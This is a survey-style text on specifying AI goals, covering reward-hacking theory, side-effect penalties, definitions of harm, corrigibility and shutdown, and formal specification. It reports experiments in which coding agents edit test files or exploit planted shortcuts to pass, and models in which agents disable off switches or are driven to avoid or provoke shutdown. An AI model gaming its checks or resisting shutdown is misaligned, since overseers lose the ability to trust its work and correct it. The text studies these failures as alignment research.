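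5. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these six assumptions, optimisation eventually drives true utility to or below any given level u, provided the floor in the sixth assumption is low enough for that u. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes. The linen example satisfies all six assumptions if its attributes are ln a and ln b, since both can fall without limit.

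The sixth assumption is the easiest to doubt. Running out of linen would do a hospital only finite harm, and a contract that guaranteed half an hour of linen a day would keep U above 1.55 whatever the robot did. The second assumption can also fail, because an omitted attribute need not decline if it doesn't compete with the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a robot that destroys omitted attributes for almost no gain, and the only remedy there is to switch it off immediately. They therefore consider an efficient robot, which gives up linen hours only to spend them on medicines. If the person builds each new proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, true utility is sure to rise, at least for small changes. At a = 1 that attribute is medicines, and at a = 5 the robot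 should stop moving hours. If it starts at a = 1 and moves one hour a day from linen to medicines, it reaches the best possible split after four days, and if no supervisor steps in, it ends the linen service after nine.

Their other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but safe to optimise however hard the robot tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would take. Two reward functions with values J₁ and J₂ are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

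J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

They are unhackable if no such pair exists, so that an improvement on one is never a loss on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot is certain either to clean or not to clean each room. Any gain on the proxy is then worth at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so raising the proxy score never lowers the owner's total.

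This no longer holds if the robot can act randomly. One robot might clean the attic with probability 0.5 and never clean anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The proxy scores the first robot higher, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and randomised policies make such small changes possible. Looking only at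 policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because they leave room for the same changes.

Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, such as a set of delivery schedules the hospital has approved in advance.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true goal. For a dishwashing robot, that includes the low proxy score and high true value of a policy that solves climate change instead. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict, because it counts only cases where the proxy's best policy is worse than current practice. Finding out how often real systems exploit a faulty goal requires measurement.

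### Specification gaming in current agents

Specification gaming means scoring well on a goal as written in a way its authors did not intend. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested for it with 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a description of what the code should do and five tests, one of which contradicted the description. For instance, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents' instructions were to follow the description, leave the test file alone, and treat passing all the tests as the condition for acceptance. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code that passed the faulty test.

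Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 episodes each. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65 per cent of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86 per cent. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Ozer and Nti added later, cheated in every episode. Few of these were misunderstandings, since the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the cheating episodes.

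Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the description took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No agent cheated in 280 episodes across seven models. The original instructions had contained two goals without ranking them, so the experiment partly measured how models resolve an ambiguous request. Ozer and Nti could make this fix only because they had planted the conflict and knew where it was.

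In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks that looked possible to do honestly, and in most of them planted a clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Opening the file counted as cheating, but noticing the clue did not. Averaged over ten categories of task, cheating rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated on software engineering but did so in 62 per cent of the mathematical research episodes. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could lower the rates a good deal but did not reliably bring them to zero. Phan and colleagues caution that a low rate shows only that an agent passed up the shortcuts they had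 planted.

There is also some evidence that training makes gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its specification 32 to 170 per cent more often. The theory predicts an increase, though some of this one is due to greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

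Closing known loopholes works well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88 per cent without making the agents less successful at their tasks. Loopholes that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with.

### The written goal as evidence

The main proposal for handling incomplete goals is that a machine should treat its written goal as evidence about what people want, and remain somewhat uncertain about what else they want.

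Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies this to a written reward function R̃. It assumes that the designer chose R̃ because it produced good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The robot then proceeds in three steps:

1. For each candidate true reward function R, it estimates how likely a designer who wanted R would have been to write R̃. The better R̃'s behaviour scores on R in the original environment, the likelier this is: P(R̃ | R) ∝ exp(β J_R(π_R̃)), where π_R̃ is the policy that R̃ produces there and β measures how reliable the designer is.
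2. It applies Bayes' rule: P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R̃ | R) P(R).
3. In a new environment, it chooses a plan that does acceptably under all the candidates that are still plausible.

Suppose the designer tested the hospital robot in a building with no sterile areas and wrote nothing about them. In a new building, a shortcut across a sterile floor saves time worth 2 points. Taken literally, the reward function attaches no penalty to crossing the floor, so the robot should cross. But the designer would have written the same function whether the true penalty was zero or 100 points, so the function gives the robot no evidence about the penalty, and the robot falls back on its prior beliefs. If it gives the 100-point penalty a probability of 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 10 points, which outweighs the 2 points saved, so the robot goes round.

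Reward learning infers the whole reward function from what people do or choose. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes people's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Developers of language models more often ask people to compare pairs of outputs. They fit a function r so that a person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and then train the model to maximise r. If people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, for example, r(A) comes out 1 point higher than r(B).

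In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine keeps learning while it works. Human and machine play a game in which they share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The machine observes the human, updates its estimate of the reward function, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, which may be to ask the human. For example, a ward may want a robot to take either the fast route or the quiet one. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking first deducts 1. If the robot assigns "fast" a probability of 60 per cent, it expects 2 points from guessing and 9 from asking, so it asks. At 99 per cent, it expects 9.8 from guessing, so it stops asking. The robot therefore defers at the right times only if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

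### Why behaviour underdetermines values

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a verifier to check that a system benefits the human within a CIRL game, but they list serious problems with learning rewards. One problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In 2023, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions a learner could not tell apart, even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data.

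Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. The rest can lead the robot to choose wrongly when the environment changes. Suppose the robot learns from porters who always take the east corridor. They may dislike disturbing patients in the west corridor, or the west door may be slow to open. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen. In a building where the west door opens quickly, however, the robot should still go east if the first explanation is right, but west if the second is.

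Human error makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner that turns R into actions. A planner that always maximises R behaves exactly like one that always minimises −R, so observation alone can't separate them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the sensible ones. If a nurse orders the same drug twice, the robot needs some assumption about people to decide whether the nurse forgot the first order or wanted a spare.

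People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and the assumptions usually work well enough. In a verified system, they become part of the specification, so somebody has to write them down and justify them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many reward-learning algorithms are very sensitive to these assumptions.

A learned reward function is still a proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. Keeping several candidate rewards, as inverse reward design does, offers more protection than settling on one. But it reduces performance, because the robot takes a detour or asks a question whenever it is in doubt. It also covers only things the robot can represent, so it can't keep a robot off a sterile floor if the robot has no concept of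 one.

### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed formal statement of values, written or learned, is enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three philosophical problems. First, data about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Second, human values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single ranking captures them. Third, a powerful system changes the world until the concepts in its specification no longer fit. For example, "consent" means less when an assistant has cultivated its users' trust because trusting users are easier to help.

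Each problem has partial solutions, but Spizzirri thinks they undermine one another. For example, keeping several objectives respects plural values only as long as those objectives retain their meaning. Spizzirri attributes the failure to closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the activity it governs. On this view, regular retraining only replaces one fixed specification with a newer one.

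This argument doesn't show that fixed specifications fail in general. Its premises concern attempts to represent human values as a whole, which a speed limit near patients doesn't try to do. Spizzirri accepts this and exempts bounded systems that people monitor. Even for more ambitious systems, Spizzirri concedes that the argument doesn't rule out a fixed approach that nobody has thought of yet.

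Spizzirri also directly contradicts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, replacing the proxy at intervals while holding the other attributes constant eventually leads to the best possible state. This guarantee assumes that people have a utility function for the successive proxies to approach, which Spizzirri denies. If Spizzirri is right, the guarantee does not apply. Even so, a hospital that revised its robot's goals every week would probably do better than one that never did.

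Spizzirri's alternative is an "open" specification, which would revise its own concepts through continuous interaction with people. No such system exists yet, and Spizzirri grants that the objection that this is a placeholder "has force". An open specification would also be awkward to verify, because a proof covers only the version it was written against.

### Goals that can be met in full

The theorems about proxies assume a system that maximizes a number. The bounded specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues require don't call for maximizing. In the linen example, the hospital could ask for at least four hours of medicine deliveries a day. The robot meets this requirement at a = 4, where true utility is 3.18, close to the maximum of 3.22.

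If the robot maximises its *probability* of reaching four hours, it again has a reason to take more time, since it can always set aside another spare hour in case of a breakdown. The hospital therefore also has to set a sufficient probability, such as 0.9999. Even then, the goal doesn't forbid the robot from overshooting, though it gives it no reason to, because spending 9.9 hours on medicines also meets the target.

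An upper limit deals with the second problem. If the robot must spend between four and six hours on medicines and the remaining time goes to linen, utility never drops below 3.18. The hospital doesn't have to mention linen in the specification. It only has to leave time for things it may have forgotten. This still relies on the robot not wasting the spare hours or ruining the linen in some other way, which is much the same efficiency assumption that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed.

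Quantilisers, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising reward, choose at random from the fraction q of ordinary plans that score best on the proxy. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would be a disaster, then with q = 0.1 the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 1,000, even if every disaster scores at the top. A smaller q gives better scores but a proportionally weaker bound.

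A specification with a threshold also has an easier standard to meet than an unhackable proxy. Every policy it accepts must be one that people would accept too, but it doesn't have to rank policies correctly. It can meet this standard by being conservative, at the expense of rejecting some good policies. For example, the robot would stop after six hours of medicine deliveries even if the wards needed seven during a flu outbreak.

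## Concepts that resist definition: harm, side effects and shutdown

A speed limit or a cap on delivery hours is easy to write down because it refers only to things the robot can measure. The hospital also wants the robot to do no harm, to leave alone anything unrelated to its task, and to stop when someone tells it to. Researchers have proposed exact definitions for all of these, but the definitions depend on inputs that somebody still has to choose, such as what a patient is entitled to expect.

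### Harm

The most detailed definition of harm comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They start from a causal model, which describes a situation with variables and with equations that determine each variable's value from the others. One variable, O, is the outcome for the person concerned. A utility function u scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d sets the level below which an outcome can count as harm. If a system does x and the outcome is o, then x harms the person when two conditions hold:

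- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: there is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′

"Caused" also has an exact meaning. Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if replacing x with x′ in the model changes the outcome to o′. Some of the other variables may be held at their actual values when making this replacement.

Suppose the robot stays in its dock, a patient misses a dose and falls ill, and the patient's utility is 0.4 instead of 1. H2 holds, because the patient would have been well if the robot had brought the medicine. H1 depends on the default. If the ward had ordered the dose, the patient could expect to get it, so d = 1 and the robot did harm. If the robot only carries linen and nobody had asked it for medicine, d = 0.4 is more sensible, and the robot only failed to help. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping.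 A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing accidents that involve several AI agents, applies this idea by tying each omission in its models to a duty.

Holding variables fixed allows the definition to handle pre-emption. Suppose the robot delivers the wrong pills and the patient falls ill, but a nurse would have delivered the same wrong pills a minute later. The most widely accepted philosophical account defines harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The patient would have fallen ill anyway, so on that account the robot did no harm. In the causal model, one can hold fixed the fact that the patient never swallowed the nurse's pills. The patient would then have stayed well without the robot's delivery, so the robot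 did harm.

A third condition, H3, covers actions that prevent something worse. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its own driver, Bob (utility 0.5). Doing nothing would have injured him more severely (utility 0). The definition counts this as harm, because hitting the fence injured Bob, but not as *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. Bob objects that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him, although the manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react and the crash was only 8 seconds away. If the model includes "alert the driver" as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Whether an action counts as strict harm therefore also depends on which alternatives the modeller lists.

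### How much harm, and compared with what

In *Quantifying Harm*, also from 2022, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give the amount of harm relative to an alternative as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. If the wards can expect a utility of 0.8, a robot that leaves a patient at 0.4 when it could have achieved 1 does 0.4 of harm. Once every patient is at 0.8, the harm is zero and the robot gains nothing by trying harder. A limit on harm therefore has the bounded form that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a specification.

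The choice of default can reverse a decision even when the facts stay the same. In one of their examples, a doctor can prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) or operate, which cures the patient (utility 1) but is fatal (utility 0) with a small probability p. If the default is full health, the drug does 0.5 of harm and surgery does p on average, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the drug for years and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery does 0.5p on average, so the drug is less harmful.

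In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) instead use a default *action*, and measure how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken it. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Eighty per cent of patients survive under either treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default action, Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent who die of it but would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative. By their measure, Treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent of patients who die under it but whom Treatment 2 would have cured, and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent.

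Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is an input, and that for a doctor who neglects a duty to treat, the default should be the treatment the guidelines require. They also offer counterexamples. In one, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The officer's choice made no difference to whether the soldier died, but one can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, and then the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

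Another of their counterexamples also applies to the hospital. Suppose a nurse forgets a patient's dose, and the linen robot could have fetched it. For the nurse to have done harm, d must be higher than the patient's actual utility. But then the linen robot did harm too, since it also left the patient below d when it could have helped. A definition based on a default action handles this case more easily, because the default can differ between agents. Neither definition specifies its own default, though, and both sides regard this flexibility as an advantage. For a specification, it is at least useful to reduce the disagreement to one explicit number or action that a hospital board can debate.

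The two treatments have identical survival statistics, so a verifier could not identify the more harmful one by counting outcomes. It would need a world model with causal equations that determine what would have happened to the same patient otherwise, and nobody can observe that directly.

In a narrow task, it can be easy to agree on the inputs to a definition of harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that narrows the set of labels a human expert chooses from. Harm is measured against the expert working alone, and the user sets a limit α on its average. For broader systems, developers and reviewers tend to fall back on thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a coding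 agent at an imaginary robot company. It counts any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews a safety case that left "severe harm" undefined, and defines it as more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in economic impact. The two documents address different risks, but a system could meet the second standard while causing 100 times the financial loss that the first allows.

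### Is a complete definition of harm possible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain one is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

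I(O; I) < H(O)

for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. The proof is a sketch with two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that is missing from I. A perfect specification would have I(O; I) = H(O), which would mean that I fully determines O, and this contradicts the first step.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. A text can fully capture something external to it. If a hospital committee decides that "too fast" means more than 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a person, the committee is outside the robot, but the formula matches its decision in every case. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory, but a specification of harm only needs to give the right yes or no for each situation.

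Young's better argument is that people use "harm" for physical injury, distress and financial loss, and weigh these differently. Young treats the meaning of a word as a probability distribution P over interpretations m and defines the word's semantic entropy as −Σ P(m) log P(m), which is zero only if everyone means the same thing. In Young's example, an AI system has to choose whether to treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Even if it could predict every medical outcome, "minimise harm" would not specify whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one patient.

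This doesn't fit well with the theorem, which assumes a single true classification O. If O exists, the proof doesn't rule out a specification that matches it. If there are only competing interpretations, the specification has no single truth to miss, and whoever writes it has to pick an interpretation that some people will reject. Young also proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree, but these are different quantities. If everyone agreed on which cases in a set were harmful, and exactly half were, H(O) would be one bit and disagreement would be zero.

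Even a sound version of the theorem would matter less than Young suggests, because a specification can be safe without being complete. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a safety metric and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. A rule that rejects every delivery contains no information about which deliveries are harmful, so its ratio is zero, yet it never lets a harmful delivery through. Young is still right that an exact definition of a disputed word has to favor one side, and that a system should be cautious where people disagree.

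### Side effects

Instead of defining harm, a designer can tell the robot to change as little as possible beyond its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty has to be a trade-off rather than a ban on irreversible changes, since some tasks require them. Their example is making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Swallowing a pill is also irreversible, so a ban would stop the hospital robot from doing its job.

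One choice for d is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be how easily the robot can get from state x to state y, with 1 for a state it is already in, 0 for one it can never reach, and values in between for states that take longer. Relative reachability is the average loss of access across all states y:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and there are two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 40 states. Ignoring travel time, a robot that has broken nothing can still reach all 40. Breaking one vase leaves 20 reachable states and gives a penalty of 0.5, while breaking both leaves 10 and gives a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline state, gives a penalty of 1 in either case, so after breaking the first vase the robot has no reason to spare the second.

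Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces states with a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions. Let V_r(s) be the most that the robot could earn from state s if r were its goal. The measure is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

This penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious but effective behaviour, at least in small simulated worlds.

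Both measures need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues tested three. The first is the starting state. The second, inaction, is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The third, stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the robot had skipped only its latest action, and it also accounts for that action's delayed effects.

They trained a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, and the agent should leave the sushi alone. In another, a belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The table shows what the agent learned to do with relative reachability, when states that took longer to reach counted for less:

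| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi off the belt | saves the vase |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase |

If side effects are measured against the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent treats a person eating it as damage to prevent. An inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward for saving the vase and then undoes the rescue. A hospital robot with this baseline might deliver a medicine and then take it away.

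Stepwise inaction did well in both worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails. If a robot driving a car on a winding road does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats is no worse than this baseline outcome, so the robot receives no penalty for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Choosing a default action when defining harm raises much the same difficulty.

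Computing relative reachability exactly also requires calculating reachability between all pairs of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. The measure counts every lost state equally, so shredding a blank form could incur the same penalty as shredding a patient's only medical record. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which would bring back the problem of specifying values. Choosing the weight of the penalty as a whole may be easier. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts this weight while the system runs and obtains guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, although somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

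### Shutdown

Side-effect penalties can also affect whether an agent disables its off switch. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent could disable a switch that would stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only lost abilities, but left it alone when the penalty also covered gained abilities, because staying on counts as a gain.

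Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), tried to define the wanted behaviour directly. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent tolerates being changed or switched off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they want the following:

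1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any new systems that it builds also obey the button.
5. Until someone presses the button, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious formula gives the agent its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the hospital robot expects 10 points from a normal day. If shutting down is worth 0 points, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by driving at visitors.

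A correction to U_S could make the robot indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so that it expects 10 points either way. This removes both incentives, but the robot then plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because a press doesn't change its expected score. It would remove the button's wiring if being slightly lighter let it earn 0.1 more points from deliveries. For the same reason, it has no incentive to build the button into any new system it creates. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their conditions, even in a very small model.

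Later work has proved more, but under restrictive assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates one agent design in several toy universes, then proves that the design is corrigible in a much broader range of universes. The proof applies only to universes that satisfy a stated constraint about preserving the agent's reward function, so applying it to the real world would require showing that the real world satisfies that constraint.

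*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) deliberately gives up the third condition. It builds on other researchers' proposals and suggests giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't manage that. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what it can do. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system break out and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. A weak system can't reach the button, so it does useful work, while a dangerously capable one switches itself off. For instance, the designers could set up a public website where a single visit opens the inner sandbox, so a system that gained free web access could shut down at once.

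Conitzer also sketches a theorem. It describes a system by a list of its capability levels and assumes that for every dangerous list there is a lower one, *a*, such that:

- a system with capabilities *a* or above can break out of the inner sandbox
- developers test a system that lies between *a* and the dangerous level before they try anything stronger
- that system immediately breaks out and presses the button
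- people then stop building stronger systems

It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion, as Conitzer acknowledges. For the result to hold, developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, capabilities could not jump too far between tests, and companies would have to resist the temptation to strengthen the inner sandbox to keep a profitable system working.

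The third assumption also depends on a definition of low impact. A system that wants to be off might first rearrange the world so that nothing can interfere with its plan, or launch other AI systems to keep it off. Conitzer therefore wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and notes that a better specification of minimal impact would help it press the button and do nothing else. The measures in the grid worlds fall far short of such a specification. The sandboxes reduce the need for a definition by making the harmless way to shut down also the easiest, but only for the abilities their designers anticipated.

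### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if someone implemented it successfully. The examples here are for the hospital robot:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot runs as trained |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety | Nurses review its deliveries |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A prompt that reads "do no harm" |
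| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | The speed limit |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states | A formula for harm with a learned detector of injuries |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Defaults that an AI system drafts for each ward and staff check |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A formula for harm with hand-written utilities and defaults for every situation |
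| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | None exists |

The causal definition of harm is aimed at Level 6, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite it as a partial attempt to specify safety by hand. But on its own it is only a template. A hospital that filled it in for a few delivery errors would have a Level 3 specification, and one that learned the utilities from data would be closer to Level 4. The side-effect measures are also meant to capture a comprehensive property, but they have been workable mainly where a computer can list every state, as at Level 3. "The motors stop within a second of a press" is an easy Level 3 rule, but "the robot has no incentive to influence the press" is much more ambitious. Conitzer's instruction to shut down gracefully would be Level 2 if the designers put it in a prompt.

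Some useful specifications don't need a general concept of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and, more controversially, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a designer can often specify what a whole system must do even when nobody can specify this for one of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt this argument, using a self-driving car as an example. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so "the object detector is correct" has no formal definition. "The car does not hit anything" is far easier to define because it refers to positions and distances.

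The specification for the whole car also shows which of the detector's mistakes matter. A car that travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 35 metres to stop. It can still stop in time if the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, but not if the detector doesn't detect the cyclist until they are 20 metres away. Seshia and colleagues propose techniques that automatically divide a system into components and infer what each must guarantee to the others. For this car, the detector might have to report every obstacle before it comes within 35 metres, even if it classifies the obstacle wrongly.

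The hospital can do the same with the wrong pills by requiring the code on each box to match the code on the order, without having to define harm. This works because the robot's important effects pass through things the hospital can measure. A chatbot, however, affects the world through what people do with its answers, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on all kinds of facts about the person's situation. One could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice it believes is harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

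## From intent to formal text: writing, translating and checking specifications

People can make mistakes when formally specifying even a rule as plain as "the code on the box must match the code on the order". The standard small example is sorting a list, which takes more attempts to specify correctly than one would expect.

### Repairing a specification of sorting

Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules out the program that always returns an empty list. But "the same items" is still ordinary English, and the obvious ways to formalise it are too loose. Suppose the input is [2, 1, 2] and the author adds one requirement at a time:

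| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every item in the output occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every item in the input occurs in the output | [1, 1, 2] |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | none |

The last requirement leaves only [1, 2, 2] and makes the three before it redundant. The finished specification has two lines:

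- for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]
- for every value v: count(v, output) = count(v, input)

The specification still has gaps. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong list, so the author must also require the program to finish, which is a liveness property. If the items are medicine orders sorted by urgency, two equally urgent orders can come out either way round, so a ward that expects first come, first served has to add a rule for ties.

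Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays. The fix is to also require every element that is in both arrays to be in the result. An automated test exposed the mistake. Across the whole set of specifications, such tests found three wrong labels and two copy-and-paste inconsistencies that the reviewers had missed.

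### Finding out what the user meant

Unlike sorting, many requests have no agreed meaning. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates". Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants [1, 3, 4], with both copies of the repeated number removed. Lahiri concludes that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so a good method should extract as much information as possible from each question it puts to the user.

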